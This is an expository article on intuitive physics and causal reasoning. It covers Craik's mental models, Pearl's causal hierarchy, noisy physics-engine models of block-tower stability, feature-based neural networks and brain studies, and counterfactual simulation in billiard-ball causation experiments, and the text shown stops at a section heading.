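# Whether people reason with internal causal models and intuitive physics, and what this implies for machine learning

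## Internal models, simulation and the rival explanations

Intuitive physics is the untaught ability to predict and explain how everyday objects and materials behave. Someone who sees a glass slide towards the edge of a table expects it to fall, knows roughly where it will land, and reaches for it before working anything out. People reason about causes just as easily. If someone's elbow knocks the glass over, they can identify the elbow as the cause and judge that the glass would otherwise still be standing. Cognitive scientists agree that people can do these things but disagree about how. One influential proposal is that the mind holds a model of its surroundings and runs it forward, much as a video game computes its next frame. Critics attribute much of the ability to rules of thumb, logical inference, or patterns learned from thousands of earlier scenes. Machine learning researchers also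 have a stake in the dispute. According to the entry on intuitive physics in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some hope to build machines that reason about objects as people do, while others don't mind how a system works as long as it scores well.

### Craik's small-scale model

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea of a model in the head its best-known form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). An engineer could find out whether a bridge will bear a train by building the bridge and sending a train across. Craik observed that thinking reaches a similar result without a bridge. The thinker translates the outside event into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world.

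Some machines of Craik's day already did something like this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water does at a given place, though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik called such a device a model because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the thing it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. He proposed that nervous systems also model things in this way. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out those actions in the model and avoid a danger it has not yet met.

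Craik offered this as a hypothesis to push until it failed, and he warned that any model must break down somewhere because it differs from its original. His notion of a model was much broader than the video-game picture that descends from it, and included words, numbers and calculating machines. According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the subject, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a version of the idea in 1896, when he described reasoners who form a diagram of their premises and experiment on it, and Craik himself thought that human reasoning ran on verbal rules. Theorists who think people judge the glass by rules can therefore claim Craik as a predecessor almost as fairly as those who think people simulate it.

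### Kinds of model

"Internal model" covers several different things, and the glass is enough to pull them apart.

A *generative model* represents how observations come about, so it can produce new examples as well as interpret given ones. Take a very small one that covers two facts, whether a glass has fallen and whether there was a crash. To produce an example, it could draw "fallen" or "not fallen" at random with the right frequency, and then draw a crash or silence to match. It could equally well draw the crash first and the glass second, because by the rules of probability

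P(fallen) × P(crash | fallen) = P(crash) × P(fallen | crash).

A model in which falling glasses cause crashes and a model in which crashes cause glasses to fall can generate the same kitchen accidents equally often. They differ only in what they predict when someone intervenes. Playing a recording of a crash doesn't make a glass fall, but you can't learn this from the observed frequencies alone. A *causal model* also represents what would change if something were altered. *Causal Reasoning* (Lagnado, 2024) treats the ability to predict the results of new interventions as the mark of a causal model. For example, if I see the lights on in a house, I infer that someone is home, but I don't infer this if I switched them on myself.

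A causal model need not run through time. "The glass falls if the push carries its centre past the edge" is a causal model. You can use it to work out what would happen if you pushed harder or moved the glass back first, without tracing the glass through any intermediate positions. Structural causal models, which are systems of equations that set each variable from its causes, work in this way. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) places them alongside probabilistic programs, which are pieces of code with random steps that follow the physical process. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine runs through time but is not a causal model. It goes through the water levels hour by hour, but none of its pulleys represents a harbour wall, so it cannot show how building one would change the tide.

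*Mental simulation* means updating an internal model step by step, where each intermediate step represents a possible state of the world, such as a glass at the edge, then tilting, then in the air. Many step-by-step computations are not simulations in this sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a computer that rotates a shape by swapping rows and columns in a table of its coordinates. Only the first and last tables represent real positions of the shape, because the ones in between are half-swapped.

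On Lagnado's account, causal models of particular situations come from an *intuitive theory*, an informal, coherent body of causal beliefs about a domain such as objects or other minds. For the glass, it would include the beliefs that pushes move things, unsupported things drop and glass shatters on hard floors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on intuitive theories illustrates the need for coherence with the list "chases squirrels, licks human faces, and chews on bones", which is not a theory of dogs because nothing ties the items together. Intuitive theories are incomplete and often wrong, as with the common belief that a moving object carries an inner impetus that gradually runs down. In *Intuitive theories*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2017) model such theories as probabilistic, generative programs.

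Finally, a *heuristic* is a quick rule that maps visible features to a judgment without simulating anything, such as "if it's near the edge, it'll fall." This rule takes almost no effort to apply and is usually right, but it fails for a glass on a non-slip mat.

### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels. *Association* questions are about what follows from an observation, such as how likely it is that a glass has fallen, given that I heard a crash. *Intervention* questions are about what follows from an action, such as whether the glass will fall if I push it. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened had something been different, such as whether a glass that I pushed off a shaking table would have fallen without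 the push. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome *y* given that one sees *x* as P(y | x) and the probability of *y* given that one brings *x* about as P(y | do(x)), and the two can differ greatly.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how hospital records can make a harmful treatment look effective. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to some disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Nobody can observe resistance directly, but most resistant people, and no one else, have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients who have it. In the records, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. But if the health service gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive,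 and if it gave the drug to no one, 40 per cent would. The drug looks effective in the records because doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to live anyway.

The analyst needs to know the mechanism, because more records of the same kind would not help. Pearl's method for such cases is to group patients by whatever affects the prescription, compare treated and untreated patients within each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. Grouping these patients by whether they have high blood pressure recovers the true 25 and 40 per cent from the records. But the analyst has to know already that blood pressure affects the prescription and that no other influence on survival does, and the records do not contain that information.

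Counterfactual questions are harder still to answer from data. Among the invented patients who went untreated and died, about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken the drug. No experiment can go back and treat those patients, so Bareinboim and colleagues can compute this figure only because they wrote the mechanism themselves. Even a perfect randomised trial leaves such questions open. If half the treated patients and half the untreated ones recover, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have got well. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost every possible set of mechanisms, data from one level of the hierarchy leave questions at the levels above undetermined, however much data or computing time one has.

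If people answer the upper two kinds of question well, they must be using something beyond observed correlations, whether they were born with it or learned it by acting on things. There is evidence that they do. Lagnado describes a barn where a small fire starts and the sprinklers put it out. Would the barn have burned if the sprinklers had failed? Someone who reasoned purely by association might answer no, because idle sprinklers usually mean no fire. People imagine the same fire with the sprinklers off and answer yes.

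Pearl concluded that systems working in a purely statistical mode, as he thought most learning systems did in 2019, cannot even express such questions. The mathematics limits what any system, not just a neural network, can settle from passive data. A system that acts and sees the results is in a better position, and Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning, which works this way, at the level of intervention.

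### The rival explanations

The simulation account has its most developed form in the *intuitive physics engine*, the hypothesis that intuitive physics runs on approximate, probabilistic simulation like that in video games. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, write its core as

s(t+1) ~ Φ(s(t)),

where s is the state of the scene (the objects with their positions, speeds, weights and so on) and Φ is the engine, which turns one state into a spread of possible next states. Uncertainty enters because people see the glass's position and speed imprecisely, and again because the engine is itself noisy, especially at collisions. If most of a handful of runs end with glass on the floor, the person judges that it will probably fall. The engine may also cut corners as game designers do, for instance by treating an ornate vase as a plain box while it flies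 through the air. Nor does it have to produce pictures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Time*, break the process into turning an image into a description of objects, stepping that description forward, and, only optionally, turning the result back into an image.

Another family of explanations uses rules. People can know that a ball in a closed box will stay there without working out its trajectory. Logical accounts treat much everyday physics this way, and qualitative physics is similar, using coarse states and directions of change (resting, tipping, falling) instead of exact numbers. A third approach relies on learned perceptual features, from a single cue such as height to the very large combinations of cues that deep neural networks pick up. On that view, people expect a glass to fall because it looks like things that fell before. In the closely related exemplar model, people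 recall earlier episodes and weigh them by their similarity to the present one.

Many researchers now think people both simulate and use rules, and they disagree mostly about how much people do of each. Davis and Marcus (2015), strong critics of the simulation account, argue in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* that simulation is at most a small part of human physical reasoning. They argue that the physics-engine account cannot handle many inferences people make easily, and that people make systematic errors a good simulator would not. Smith and colleagues, who favour simulation, accept that people also use rules, but add that people sometimes simulate even where a rule like the one about the box would give the answer. A mixed theory can fit almost any result unless it specifies in advance when people simulate and when they use a rule, and Smith and colleagues describe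 how people choose between the two as an open question.

Arguments in this area often fail to distinguish three claims: that people have internal models, that they use one for the judgment at hand, and that machines need one. People can have a model without using it. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged how turning one gear in a chain would move another. At first, people took longer when there were more gears in between, as if they were turning them one by one. Then they discovered a rule that let them answer without working through the chain, though they could presumably still picture the gears turning.

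The claim about machines needs its own evidence, and the kind of model matters. Pearl holds that a machine needs a grasp of cause and effect to reach human-level intelligence. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, argue that step-by-step simulation can play at most a limited role in many physical reasoning tasks for AI. Both could be right, since a causal model need not simulate events step by step. There is some evidence that working through intermediate steps helps particular systems. Wang and colleagues showed two image generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, five frames of a moving scene and asked for a picture of it two seconds later. The errors were generally smaller when the generators first had to draw the moments in between, and drawing more of them helped more. The result is limited to those generators and scenes,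 and leaves open whether a differently built system would need the intermediate steps.

### What could tell the rivals apart

Response times are the oldest kind of evidence for mental simulation. If people simulate a process in their heads, longer processes should take them longer. The gear results fit this prediction, but as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, they would also fit if people reasoned logically from each gear to the next. Another test varies uncertainty instead of length. In an experiment by Hamrick, Smith and others, people predicted whether a ball would go through a hole, and they were slower when the physics engine's forecast was close to fifty-fifty. A model in which people keep simulating until they feel confident accounted for the delays with an average of only two to four simulations per decision. But any process that gathers evidence until it reaches a confidence threshold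 would also slow down on close cases.

People sometimes rate "ball A hits ball B and B ends up in the goal" as more likely than "B ends up in the goal", though it can't be, since the second includes every case of the first. Critics took this as a sign that people were not simulating the scene. Bass and colleagues replied that people leave ball A out of their simulation unless the question mentions it, and this idea of partial simulation predicted the size of the error across a range of scenes. That is a good reply because the predictions could have failed. But each such repair makes the meaning of "simulation" looser. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues respond by setting out three commitments that they think any simulation account must keep, and argue that stating them openly makes the theory look implausible.

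Testing people on new situations is probably the best way to tell the rival explanations apart. When people watch two objects collide and judge which is heavier, a weighted average of just 50 remembered collisions can match their performance. The same method should fail for stacks of blocks, because the number of possible stacks is enormous and people can judge ones they have never seen. A short list of cues has a similar problem when the question changes from whether a stack will fall to which way it will fall. A large neural network is much harder to rule out because it may have learned thousands of cues, so a fair test has to use scenes unlike any in its training.

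Brain recordings offer another kind of evidence. Fischer and colleagues found areas towards the front and top of the brain that respond more when people predict or watch physical events. These areas overlap with those for planning actions and using tools. Researchers later decoded an object's weight, or the stability of a scene, from activity in them. These findings show where the brain represents such information but not how it computes it, since a rule or a learned cue for "unstable" would also produce activity that researchers could decode. Activity that represented a glass's predicted intermediate positions in order, while the real glass stood still on the table, would be much harder to explain without simulation.

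## Judging whether a tower of blocks will fall

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) made the theory of an intuitive physics engine testable by writing it as a program and comparing its answers with people's. They mostly used towers of toy blocks. A computer can hold a complete description of such a tower, and people immediately have an opinion about whether it will fall, even though nobody can work out the physics of ten jumbled blocks at a glance. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have used block towers ever since, which makes their results unusually easy to compare.

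### The engine as a procedure

The program starts from the true position of every block. It shifts each block a little at random, to stand for the imprecision of sight, and adds a small random push, to stand for a draught or a knock that the viewer can't rule out. It then passes the altered scene to an existing simulator of rigid bodies, the Open Dynamics Engine, which applies simple mechanical rules over and over across very short intervals until the blocks have moved or stayed put. The program measures whatever the question asks about, for example the share of blocks that fell. Then it returns to the true scene, draws new random errors and repeats. Its judgment is the average over k runs:

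judgment = (1/k) × [q(E(s₁, f₁)) + … + q(E(s_k, f_k))]

Here sᵢ is the scene as imagined on run i, fᵢ is the push, E is the simulator, and q is the question, written as a measurement on the final scene. The program's behaviour depends on three numbers: σ, the typical error in a block's position; φ, the size of the unseen push; and μ, how many times heavier the viewer thinks a heavy block is than a light one.

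Asking a different question requires changing only the query, q. The same simulation runs that show whether a tower falls also show which way it falls and how far the blocks scatter, and this is most of the theory's appeal. However, the program's input is the true layout of the blocks plus some error, not a picture, so it models the physical reasoning and assumes that vision can supply the layout.

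A tower of two blocks shows the effect of noise. Suppose the blocks are equally wide and the top one sticks out to the right by 0.4 of a width. The tower stands, because the top block falls only if its offset exceeds 0.5, when its centre is no longer above the lower block. Now suppose there is no push, and the viewer perceives each block's position with an error of σ = 0.2 widths. The error in the offset combines both errors, so its standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The perceived offset passes 0.5 whenever this error exceeds 0.1 to the right, which happens in about 36 per cent of draws. (The error makes the block fall to the left in fewer than one draw in a thousand.) A simulator with perfect mechanics but slightly imprecise vision therefore gives a stable tower a 36 per cent chance of falling.

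A viewer who runs this simulation five times and goes with the majority will say "fall" about a quarter of the time. With hundreds of runs, the viewer would almost always say "stand". So a person who runs it only a few times can give different answers to the same tower on different occasions.

Errors also add up with height. If a taller tower had four joints like this one, and each held or failed independently, all four would hold in only about 17 per cent of runs, even though the real tower stands. Battaglia and colleagues included a tower of this sort, balanced so delicately that nearly every slightly altered copy collapses. Both people and the noisy program rated it among the most unstable. The researchers give the same explanation for why balanced stones look startling.

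Psychologists call models that combine Newton's laws with imprecise perception *noisy Newtonian* models. Earlier ones dealt with one or two objects, such as a moving ball striking a resting one. In such collisions, people tend to overestimate the weight of the moving ball. Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023) explain in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* that imprecise estimates of speed can produce this error even in someone whose physics is correct. But researchers could explain away many errors by assuming enough noise in the right place, though perhaps not the errors people make about balance beams, which critics cite. Noise explains more when researchers estimate its size from one question and then use it to predict the answers to others.

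### The five experiments of 2013

Battaglia and colleagues did roughly that. In their first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. The program's answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose σ and φ to fit these ratings best, which gave a σ of a fifth of a block's shorter side and a φ of roughly the force of a light tap. When they removed the noise, so that the program reported what would really happen, the correlation fell to 0.64. People were right only 66 per cent of the time, so a program that was always right was a poor model of them. The participants saw what the tower did after each answer, which could have taught them the task, but ten others who got no feedback gave almost the same ratings.

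The later experiments kept σ and, except in the last, φ.

| Question | Full program | Program with something left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 without noise |
| 2. Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 without noise |
| 3. Will it fall, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.80 | 0.63 if all blocks weigh the same |
| 4. Which way, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.78 | 0.41 if all blocks weigh the same |
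| 5. Which colour falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 without the obstacles on the table |
| 5. The same, with the bump's direction shown | 0.86 | 0.64 without the obstacles on the table |

The most informative experiments varied the weight of the blocks. Some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and their colour showed which. The towers came in pairs with identical shapes that differed only in which blocks were heavy, so a program that ignored weight had to give both towers in a pair the same answer. People's answers changed between the two towers, and these changes correlated with the full program's (0.73 for whether the tower would fall and 0.50 for the direction). The program fit people's answers best when μ, the weight ratio it assumed, was 8, close to the true ratio of 10.

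The fifth experiment differed most from the first. People imagined that someone bumped a table hard enough to knock blocks off it, and judged whether red or yellow blocks were more likely to end up on the floor. The blocks varied in shape and number, and some tables had short barriers along their edges. The researchers had to raise φ from a tap to a bump, but left the rest of the program unchanged. When an arrow showed where the bump came from, leaving that information out of the program lowered its fit to people's judgments only from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance.

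Battaglia and colleagues estimated how many simulations people run from how much their answers varied when they saw the same tower repeatedly. Averaging over more simulations makes these answers more consistent, and people's answers varied about as much as the program's did when it averaged three to seven. Hamrick, Smith and others inferred a similar number, two to four, from response times. The first estimate assumes that all the variation comes from sampling, so if drifting attention also contributes, the true number is higher. Battaglia and colleagues also found signs that people switch to a heuristic when a simulation would need too much time and precision to be useful.

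### From blocks to liquids

Liquids seem harder to simulate in the head than towers, because a splash has far more moving parts. In *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019) tested a very crude simulation that treats the liquid as about 50 particles pushing on their neighbours, where a video game would use a thousand or more. In the first experiment, 65 people saw a blob of water or honey above a random set of obstacles and predicted how much of it would flow into each of two basins. For water, the program's predictions correlated with people's at 0.92, against 0.76 for both an accurate simulation and a neural network trained on 10,000 such scenes. To fit this well, the program had to slow the liquid down as it fell, so in this case the theory can't assume that people simulate correct mechanics, just as it doesn't assume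 that they see the scene precisely.

The first set of scenes couldn't show whether people took the kind of liquid into account, since water and honey often ended up in much the same place. For a second experiment, with 21 people, the team chose scenes in which the two liquids went different ways and asked how much would land in a cup. The program's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.57 for water and 0.81 for honey. The team also tested a heuristic without dynamics, in which liquid goes straight down unless something blocks it, then follows the obstacle's surface to the edge. For honey, the heuristic scored 0.79, nearly the same as the simulation, so testing honey alone could not have distinguished a simulator from a simple rule. For water, it scored −0.22, meaning its predictions tended to run opposite to people's judgments. The simulation's advantage was that one program,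 with a few settings changed, could handle both liquids.

### Judging from features

Battaglia and colleagues also tested a model that used no simulation and instead combined visible features of the tower, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. It predicted people's judgments less well than the physics engine in every experiment, even though they had to tailor it to each one. They doubted that any method based on such features could be both general and compact enough to learn in a lifetime. But they chose the features by hand, whereas a neural network can learn its own.

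In *Human-Like Judgments of Stability Emerge from Purely Perceptual Features*, Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) started with a network trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left its features almost unchanged and trained a small classifier on them to tell stable towers from unstable ones, using 25,000 pictures for each height from two to six blocks. The classifier judged 92 per cent of the two-block towers and 79 per cent of the six-block towers correctly, while people judged 94 and 80 per cent correctly. Its answers had a correlation of 0.723 with the average person's, close to the 0.726 correlation between individual people's answers and those of the rest of the group.

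A companion paper by the same researchers, *Shared Representations of Stability in Humans, Supervised, & Unsupervised Neural Networks*, tested how well twelve features of a tower predicted the answers given by the networks and by 81 people. The best predictor for both was the largest distance, across all the joints in the tower, between the centre of a block and the centre of everything stacked above it. This distance accounted for 91.6 per cent of the variance in people's answers and about 94 per cent in the networks'. The researchers concluded that "we may not always need physics to make physical inferences".

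That is an odd lesson to draw from this feature. With equal blocks, the tower falls exactly when the feature exceeds half a block's width, so measuring it amounts to applying the relevant law of statics. The result also can't show whether people simulate the tower or just measure the feature. In a two-block tower, the feature is the offset between the blocks, and the noisy engine's probability of predicting a fall rises smoothly with it, from about 8 per cent when the blocks are flush to 36 per cent at an offset of 0.4 block widths and 50 per cent at 0.5. Someone who measured the offset with the same blurred sight and compared it with 0.5, without simulating anything, would predict a fall equally often.

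Simulating a tower and measuring its geometry give different answers when the blocks differ in weight, or when the question is which way the tower will fall or what happens if the table is bumped. One can extend the measurement, for example by using the centre of mass instead of the geometric centre, but each extension adds more physics. The result is a causal model that doesn't simulate the fall over time, which makes it a serious alternative to simulation but still very different from pattern recognition.

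Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, showed adults and five- and six-year-olds a single object tilted on the edge of a table and asked whether it would fall onto the table or to the ground. Objects with different heights but the same centre got the same answers, so people were not going by height alone. When only the centres differed, adults' answers differed but children's did not. Four simple models of the object's geometry together accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in adults' answers and 83 per cent in children's, and the object's centre contributed most. A network trained on ImageNet accounted for 80 per cent in adults and 69 per cent in children. Liu and colleagues conclude that people can judge the direction of a fall without simulating it, at least for one simple object.

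Whether a tilted object falls again depends on its centre of mass. People were cautious, judging that objects would fall at smaller tilts than they really would, while every model erred in the opposite direction. The network also treated the two objects with matching centres of mass as different, perhaps because it relied on height. Response times give mixed evidence on whether people run a full simulation. People took no longer to judge long falls than short ones, which counts against a full simulation, but they did take longer when the object had to turn through a greater angle.

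*Humans and convolutional neural networks prioritize similar visual features in intuitive physics judgments* (Calabro, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on pictures of towers and compared its answers on new towers with the judgments of 500 people. The network's answers correlated with people's at 0.718, and those of a physics engine at only 0.406. But this engine had no noise and gave the true outcome as a yes or no, and the 2013 experiments had already shown that the true outcome predicts people's judgments poorly. Calabro and colleagues used the engine as a benchmark for accuracy and left the comparison with a noisy engine to future work. Zhang, Wu and others had made that comparison in 2016, and their noisy engine matched people's errors better than networks did.

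Calabro and colleagues also tracked the eyes of 40 people and found that they looked at the parts of the picture that most affected the network's answer. But people who were simulating the tower would presumably look at those parts too, such as a block that sticks out. The network agreed with people better than with the true outcomes (0.509), even though it was trained on those outcomes. The network and people may simply have trouble with the same close calls.

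Aulet, Konuk and Cantlon (2024), in *Humans and deep neural networks can use perceptual features to determine object stability*, tried to show that people pick up perceptual features linked to stability even when they have no reason to simulate. Ten adults saw a tower upside down and then had to find the identical picture next to a different one. They were slower when both pictures showed stable towers or both showed unstable ones. This is fair evidence that stable towers look alike to people, though it doesn't show that people use the likeness when they judge whether a tower will fall. Aulet, Konuk and Cantlon also found that networks could still sort towers better than chance after the pictures had been cut into a ten-by-ten grid and scrambled. A scrambled picture no longer shows a tower that could stand or fall, so whatever the networks used to sort these pictures can't have been much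 like an understanding of support.

The best argument that people judge stability from visual features, rather than by simulating the fall, is how quickly they do it. They can judge from a glimpse shorter than a twentieth of a second, which seems to leave little time for several simulations. When Conwell and colleagues showed towers for a quarter of a second and required an answer within a second and a half, people scored between 66 and 77 per cent, well above chance but well below their scores without a time limit. However, a mental simulation might run much faster than the fall itself, and nobody has measured how fast.

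### Transfer across scenes, in networks and in brains

If people judge stability from the look of towers, the skill should stay with towers. Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, tested this with block towers, photographs of objects in steady or precarious positions, and photographs of people in steady or precarious positions. They trained classifiers on the features of a network that had learned to name objects, much as Conwell and colleagues had. Within one kind of scene the classifiers did better than chance, with 60 per cent right for towers, 75 per cent for objects and 71 per cent for people. A classifier that had trained on one kind of scene and then faced another was close to guessing. (Aulet and colleagues found better transfer, but all their pictures came from block towers.)

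These numbers come with a large caveat, because each photographic set had only 14 steady and 14 precarious pictures, which gave a classifier very little from which to learn what precarious situations have in common. Pramod and colleagues also limit their claim to networks trained to name objects, and say that a network trained extensively on natural pictures of stability might well transfer.

They then showed the photographs to 13 people in a brain scanner. To find the areas that Fischer and colleagues had linked to physical prediction in 2016, they reused that team's task. People watch a film in which the camera circles an unstable tower, and answer either "where will it fall?" or "more blue or yellow?". The film is the same for both questions, and *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference*, a later study with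 the same task, reports that the questions are equally difficult. The areas that respond more to the first question are what the researchers call the physics network. If a region in this network represents instability in general, its pattern of activity for teetering objects should look more like its pattern for teetering people than its pattern for steady people.

Pramod and colleagues found that the physics network's patterns for steady and precarious scenes carried over between two kinds of photograph. The region that specialises in recognising objects could distinguish steady from precarious within one kind, but its patterns did not carry over to the other. The physics network's patterns did not carry over to scenes of people in danger from animals, so they don't just reflect alarm. The network was also more active for physically unstable scenes than for stable ones, but showed no such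 difference for the animal scenes. An area that handles visual motion responded more to all the threatening scenes, including those with animals.

The researchers take the extra activity as a sign of simulation because an unstable scene contains more to simulate. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. These regions overlap with those for planning actions, so the activity could come from getting ready to grab a teetering vase. They also overlap with a system that becomes active in demanding tasks of many kinds, so the activity could reflect the difficulty of the task. The transfer is better evidence. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* (Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher, 2019) found that these regions represent an object's weight in the same way whatever scene reveals it. Together, the two results suggest that the brain stores physical properties in a form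 that doesn't depend on how the scene looks. But a rule could use those properties as well as a simulator could. A scanner is also too slow to catch a sequence of imagined states, and recordings from monkeys' neurons are better suited to that.

### Towers compared with other physical tasks

Towers are a narrow sample of everyday physics, as Mitko and Fischer (2020) point out in *When it all falls down*. They add that people may judge towers by different means than they use for other physical scenes. If people learned separate cues for each kind of scene, someone who was good with towers would not necessarily be good with other scenes. Mitko and colleagues tested this by giving 71 people five tasks. Participants predicted which way a tower would topple, followed a hidden disc as it bounced around an arena, judged which of two colliding bowling balls was heavier, judged a canister's weight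 from the way someone lifted it, and predicted whether a ball rolling down a ramp would knock an object off its platform.

The team used half of each person's answers to compute a single score that best captured what the five tasks had in common, then tested it on the other half. For four of the tasks, the score predicted people's results about as well as their own results on that task did. The exception was the bowling-ball task, where people differ in how strongly they overestimate the moving ball. Among another 80 people, the ability to rotate shapes mentally and remember positions explained only about a fifth of the differences in physics scores. A short version of the test also predicted, but only moderately (a correlation of about 0.35), how well 219 people could tell whether real household objects would slide or roll down a ramp.

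The result is evidence against the idea that people use a separate set of shortcuts for each scene. Mitko and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't favour simulation over general physical rules, and that people may use either or a mixture of the two. They also cite earlier work from their laboratory in which people with vivid visual imagery were no better at such tasks, which fits the view that simulation need not produce mental pictures.

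Stability also affects how people remember towers. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, showed 100 people random six-block towers for one second and had them rebuild the towers on screen from memory, without mentioning stability. A physics engine then tested the copies. Of 56 towers that were originally unstable, people rebuilt 36 as more stable, 9 as less stable and 11 as equally unstable. With four-block towers and another 100 people, 18 were rebuilt as more stable, 1 as less stable and 13 as equally unstable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because instability attracts attention and memory tends to exaggerate whatever stands out. The shift also appeared among the copies whose outlines closely matched the originals. Careless copying might still explain part of it, because most of the random towers were stable and a careless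 copy of an unusual tower tends to be more typical.

Uddenberg and colleagues suggest that people may want to tidy the towers, remember that each block sat safely on the one below, or expect things to be stable. Whichever explanation is right, the finding is a problem for one assumption of the 2013 program, which treats a person's mental picture of the scene as the true layout with errors equally likely in every direction. If people's memories are biased towards stability, this assumption is wrong, and a simulator that started from a remembered tower would predict too few collapses. It is unknown whether this happens when the tower is still in view.

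### Training networks on stability

A machine can sort towers of equal blocks by stability without a simulator. Conwell and colleagues' classifiers used features from networks that had not been taught about stability, and they reached 86 and 88 per cent on towers that people got 84 per cent right. Learned systems can fail on scenes that are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the examples they trained on, even when the difference is slight. In their first paper, Conwell and colleagues also used a network that had learned only to reproduce pictures of towers. Its classifier got 80 per cent of two-block towers right when they came from the same batch as the training pictures, but did no better than chance on the two-block towers that people had judged. Bates and colleagues' network for honey had zero correlation with people in their second experiment, which they attributed to having picked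 test scenes that were unusual compared with the training set.

Conwell and colleagues partly solved this problem by training the classifier to report where the blocks were, instead of training it on the labels "stable" and "unstable", and then applying the rule about centres to the reported positions. With the same features, accuracy rose at every tower height, from a range of 50 to 64 per cent to a range of 62 to 78 per cent. The network already contained the information, but training on the labels extracted it poorly. This modestly supports building some physical structure into a system, such as objects with positions and a rule that applies to them, whether or not the rule involves simulation. All of these networks were small by present standards, so their failures are weak evidence of how larger ones trained on more varied scenes will perform.

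A network can learn to label towers "stable" by association, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, but choosing how to steady a tower is a question about intervention. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) includes both tasks. A model that takes in pictures and answers in text either judges whether a tower is stable or says how far to move its top block to make it more stable. Both answers depend on how far the block sits from the centre. A system that has learned to represent that distance should need little extra training to go from the first task to the second, while one that has only learned what falling towers look like would have to learn the second task from scratch.

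## Judging which ball caused the outcome

Judging what caused a past event, such as a tower's collapse, often requires a counterfactual. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues cite a football rule as an example in *Eye-tracking causality*. When a defender deflects a shot into their own net, it counts as an own goal only if the shot was not already on target.

Psychologists use animated billiard balls to study how people judge causes. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues showed people short clips of a table from above. In the clips, ball A strikes ball B, which either goes through a gate in the wall or misses it. Viewers moved a slider to rate how much A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so.

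### Removing a ball and running the scene again

The *counterfactual simulation model* assumes that people have a noisy physics engine like the one in the block-tower program. An engine alone can only work out how balls move from a given start. To judge causes, the model also needs a way to edit the scene. It deletes A and lets B roll on from the moment when the two would have met. At each time step it turns B's direction by a small random angle, because viewers can't extrapolate a path exactly. It repeats this many times and counts how often the result differs from what really happened:

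P(A made the difference) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

Here e is the actual outcome, e′ is the outcome without A, and S is everything the viewer saw. Suppose B went through the gate after the collision, and the model reruns the scene 100 times without A. If B goes through in 30 runs and misses in 70, A's causal rating should be about 0.7, or 70 on a 100-point slider. If the collision had instead knocked B wide, the outcome would differ from what happened only in the 30 runs where B goes through, so the rating for "A prevented it" should be about 0.3.

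In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips and judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Another 41 rated A's causal role in the same clips. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96. But the clips also differed in what actually happened, so people could have based their causal ratings on the visible collision.

The next experiment, with 82 people, ruled out that possibility by using pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In one clip, a brick stood on B's original path, so B would have hit it if A had not knocked B aside and through the gate. In the other, the brick stood elsewhere, and B would have gone in without any help. People gave A much more credit in the first clip. Other pairs used a teleport that would have carried B to the gate if it was on. People's ratings changed depending on whether the teleport was on, even though they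 had no memories of teleport collisions to draw on. How narrowly B actually went in or missed had little effect on the ratings.

The noisy simulation had a correlation of 0.96 with people's judgments of what B would have done, compared with 0.86 for a simulation without noise. Its correlation with the causal ratings was 0.92. Among people who first answered questions about A's absence, causal ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with their own earlier answers, but these people had also watched each clip again with A removed. People who rated causes first, before hearing anything about removing a ball, provide a fairer test. Their causal ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the counterfactual judgments they made later.

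### Whether, how and sufficiency

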